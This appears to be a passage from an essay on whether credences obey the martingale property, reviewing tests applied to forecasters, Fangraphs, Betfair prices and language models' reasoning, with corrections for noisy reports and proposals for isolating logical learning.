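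Too little movement in a single record is no evidence of incoherence. Suppose a politician has an even chance of winning, and will win unless he makes a gaffe before election day. If he never makes one, a coherent observer's credence rises from 1/2 to 1 in tiny steps, and the squares of those steps sum to almost zero. A researcher needs many records to detect too little movement.

The average of (2p − 1)(p − q) also shows which errors the test can detect. It is positive when credences tend to drift back towards 1/2, as they do if someone overreacts to news or forgets what she knew before. It is negative when they tend to drift away from 1/2, which can happen if she underreacts to news or reads all of it as confirming what she already thinks.

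### Forecasters, baseball and betting

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to a forecasting project that ran from 2011 to 2014. Its organisers recruited volunteers through professional societies, research centres and alumni associations, and encouraged them to keep updating their forecasts of world events. The data contain 593,218 credences from 3,408 people about 291 events. On average, uncertainty fell by 0.0683 per change in credence, and the squared change was 0.0137 larger than that. By this measure, the forecasters' credences moved about 20% too much.

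Excess movement seems to be a stable personal trait. Among people who made more forecasts than average, a forecaster's excess movement in the first half of a year correlated at 0.71 with her excess in the second half. Careless reporting could also produce excess movement, but to explain all of it, reports of a 50% credence would typically have to be off by about 13 percentage points, which Augenblick and Rabin find implausible. But the organisers paid people for taking part, not for accuracy, so some carelessness is likely.

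Estimates from the baseball website Fangraphs showed the opposite pattern. After each play, the website estimates a team's chance of winning by looking up how often teams won from similar positions in the previous ten years or so. Over 11,753 games, its estimates moved about 7% too little. As one explanation, Augenblick and Rabin suggest that the game has changed. If teams with a late lead now win more often than they used to, the website will underestimate their chance until the game ends.

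Prices on Betfair, a British betting exchange, came closest to satisfying the martingale property. In about 286,000 sporting events, they moved 4.6% more than the property allows, and only 1.2% more once Augenblick and Rabin removed the smallest trades. We would expect this if traders exploit predictable price changes, as the traders in logical induction do.

Errors in belief changes can cancel, leaving an average close to the ideal. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. A market with the right mixture of these two errors would pass the movement test.

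Much larger failures appear outside forecasting and betting. Brown and Chan (2025) used a nationally representative survey in *How Much Can I Make?* to study what people expect to earn. Movement in these expectations was 518% of the fall in uncertainty, and simulations suggested that errors in the answers could not easily explain all of the excess. This percentage is hard to compare with the forecasters' 20% excess, though, since a very small fall in uncertainty can be enough to make it large.

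### The Martingale Score

Another test fits a straight line to the changes:

change in credence = a + b × starting credence.

The martingale property implies that the expected change is 0 for every starting credence, so a and b should both be 0. If the slope b is positive, high credences tend to rise relative to low ones, which suggests that the reasoner is becoming entrenched in its first opinion. With a slope of 0.1, for example, a credence of 0.9 might rise to 0.94 on average while a credence of 0.1 fell to 0.06. If b is negative, high credences tend to fall relative to low ones, which suggests the reasoner had overreacted.

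*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) uses this slope to measure how language models' beliefs change as they reason. The study tested six models from 2024 and the first half of 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on three kinds of question: forecasts of real events, contested opinions from an internet forum, and whether a conference would accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. The models either reasoned step by step or debated with a copy of themselves. GPT-4o, as the judge, scored the belief expressed in each step as a number.

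When the models reasoned step by step, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and type of question. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. These slopes are for a single step, so the effect can build up over a long chain of reasoning. Instructions to think critically made almost no difference overall, and the average slope was 0.072 with them and 0.075 without any instructions. Debate seemed to help with forecasts, where 12 of the 18 slopes were negative and none was clearly different from 0.

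The slope was also related to accuracy. In step-by-step forecasting, a slope of 0.04 accompanied an average squared error above 0.25, the error from always answering 50%.

No new evidence reached the models while they were reasoning, so any real change of credence was logical learning in a broad sense. But it isn't clear that their credences changed. Writers often set out the considerations before giving a verdict, and language models have learned from such writing. A model whose credence never changed could therefore sound more and more confident as it went on. Two human raters largely agreed with GPT-4o, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.72, but they read the same text and could have made the same mistake.

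The score also leaves out a, the constant in the equation. A model whose credences all rose by five percentage points at every step would have a perfect score of 0, although anyone could predict its changes.

### Asking the same question again

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) do without a judge in *From Drift to Coherence*. They ask a language model the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in view, and read the probability of each option directly from the model. Suppose the model gives option A a probability of 60% for its first answer. Its probability of A for the tenth answer will depend on the previous nine, but the average of that probability over all the ways the first nine could go, weighted by how likely the model is to give each set of answers, should still be 60%.

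In Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, this average drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. The drift was smaller when the prompt already contained five answers the model had given separately, and also after Kim and colleagues trained the model to make its early probabilities match its later ones.

Reducing drift didn't always improve the model's probabilities. On a quiz of common-sense questions, adding the five answers to the prompt raised accuracy from 50% to 78%, the same as when the model is asked once in the ordinary way. But the typical gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from 0.13 to 0.20. Adding the training as well reduced the gap to 0.07. Kim and colleagues conclude that the martingale property is necessary for coherent beliefs but doesn't make them well calibrated. Training a model to match its own later probabilities is much like a reasoner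 adopting the beliefs it expects to hold later.

Unlike the other tests, this one checks whether the model's probabilities conflict with each other. The possible futures come from those probabilities, so a failure shows a conflict whatever the right answer is. This isn't a test of logical learning, because the model does no reasoning between one answer and the next.

### Noisy reports

Random errors in reported credences can make a coherent reasoner look as if it overreacts. Imagine a group in which half the people have a credence of 0.4 and half have 0.6, and nobody ever changes her mind. Each report has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. Someone whose report is too high today will probably give a lower one tomorrow, so the slope comes out negative. The variance of the true credences is 0.01 and that of the errors is 0.0025, which makes the slope

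−0.0025 / (0.01 + 0.0025) = −0.2.

The errors also add 2 × 0.0025 = 0.005 to the squared change at every step.

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, correct for both effects. For the slope, they use the report before the current one:

b = Cov(next change, previous report) / Cov(current report, previous report),

where Cov is the covariance. The next change contains the errors in the current and next reports, but not the error in the previous one. In the imaginary group, the top of the fraction is therefore 0, as it should be. To correct the movement test, they use the fact that random errors make successive changes reverse each other. They estimate the size of the errors from these reversals and subtract their effect.

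A check of the method used 300 simulated runs of an ideal reasoner with noisy reports. Without the correction, the slope was −0.035, so the reasoner seemed to overreact. With the correction, the slope was 0.002, not distinguishable from 0.

Akke and colleagues then tested five more recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on searches for the best chemical or biological design. In one task, a model chose combinations of ingredients, concentration and temperature for a reaction, was given the yields, and chose again, for ten rounds. A judge model used the first model's reasoning to estimate the probability that the first model assigned to each ingredient or setting being part of the best combination. This gave 673,702 credences from 1,350 runs.

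Even after the correction, the slopes were negative and the credences moved too much at every step, whether the models saw the real chemical names or meaningless labels. The credences moved about three times as much after the first results as in later rounds. Akke and colleagues conclude that the models overreacted to new data and were not entrenched in their first opinions.

This is compatible with the results of He and colleagues, whose models were reasoning without new data. A reasoner can overweight its first impression while only thinking, and still overweight new results when they arrive. Noise doesn't explain the positive slopes, because independent errors would have lowered them.

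The correction for movement may remove some genuine overreaction, because a model that overreacts in one round and recovers in the next also produces reversals. Both corrections also assume that errors in successive reports are independent. If the judge misread a model in much the same way for two or three rounds and then stopped, some of the error would remain after correction and look like overreaction.

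### What passing or failing shows

A coherent reasoner can fail these tests because it started with bad information. Suppose a hundred people each draw a coin from Anna's box, in which half the coins have two heads, but they have been told that 90% do. They toss their coins, and about 75 see heads. Those 75 condition correctly and raise their credence that their coin has two heads from 0.9 to 0.9/0.95, or about 0.95. The other 25 lower theirs to 0. The average credence falls from 0.9 to 0.71. Anyone who knew what was in the box could have predicted this fall, but each of the hundred people was coherent and expected no change on average. Augenblick and Rabin exclude such cases by assuming that the starting credence matches the real frequency.

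The way researchers select their data can produce the same result. Suppose everyone knows what is in the box and starts at 1/2, but a researcher studies only the people whose credence changed by more than 0.3. These are the people who saw tails, and their credences all fell to 0. Selecting questions by what happened later can therefore make any reasoner look predictable. Researchers avoid this problem if they select questions using only what people know in advance.

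Even when belief changes really are predictable, the pattern alone doesn't show why. Suppose a forecaster hears some news on Monday and her credence rises a little every day until Friday. She may have underrated the news at first, or she may have needed four days to work out what it implied. Only the second involves logical learning, but her recorded credences would be the same in both cases.

A person who knows very little can easily pass the movement test. Someone who answers 50% to every question until she learns the outcome has a movement of 0.25 and a fall in uncertainty of 0.25 each time. The movement test can't detect any error in a change that starts from exactly 1/2, because 2p − 1 is then 0. A person who always moved from 1/2 to 3/4, whatever the evidence, would therefore pass. Carol, whose credences in X, Y and "X or Y" were incoherent, would pass both tests as long as she didn't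 change those credences.

The movement test can also catch errors that a calibration check misses. A forecaster might forget everything except the latest piece of evidence but interpret that piece correctly. When she says 80%, the event happens 80% of the time, so she is well calibrated. But her credence keeps jumping without settling, which the movement test detects.

### Isolating logical learning

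Researchers could use mathematical claims to test whether thinking alone changes credences in predictable ways. They would record a person's credence in each claim, let her calculate for a fixed time, record her credence again, and then tell her the answer. None of the studies above did this. The study by He and colleagues came closest, but its questions were about events and opinions, and many of the opinion questions have no agreed answer.

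A researcher could, for instance, ask a person whether randomly chosen six-digit numbers are prime. About 7.7% of them are, so 0.077 is a sensible credence before any calculation. Suppose the person then has just enough time to test whether 2, 3, 5 or 7 divides the number. If one of them does, her credence should fall to 0. About 22.9% of six-digit numbers have none of these factors, and about 33.5% of those are prime, so if she finds no factor, her credence should rise to 0.335. Her average credence after the test should therefore be 0.229 × 0.335, or about 0.077, the same as before. If her credence typically rose to 0.5 when she found no factor, she would be overreacting to her own calculation. She learns nothing about the world during the test, so the researcher wouldn't need to wonder whether she had misread some news.

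The researcher also knows the starting frequency, so he could tell whether she began with a bad estimate. He could measure the noise in her reports by asking her about some numbers twice, without giving her time to calculate in between.

Researchers could stop a language model partway through a calculation, record its credence, and let a hundred copies continue from that point, with some randomness in how each one reasons. The average of the hundred final credences would show how the credence tends to change from that point, so researchers wouldn't have to pool different questions. They would need to get the initial credence from a separate copy, since stating it might affect the reasoning that followed.

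Researchers could also ask the reasoner, before it calculates, which credences it might end up with and how likely it thinks each one is. If the average of those credences, weighted by their probabilities, differed from its present credence, it would be making the same mistake as the reasoner whose credence was 0.6 but who expected it to average 0.7 later. Comparing these forecasts with the credences it reached, over many claims, would show how well it can predict its own thinking.
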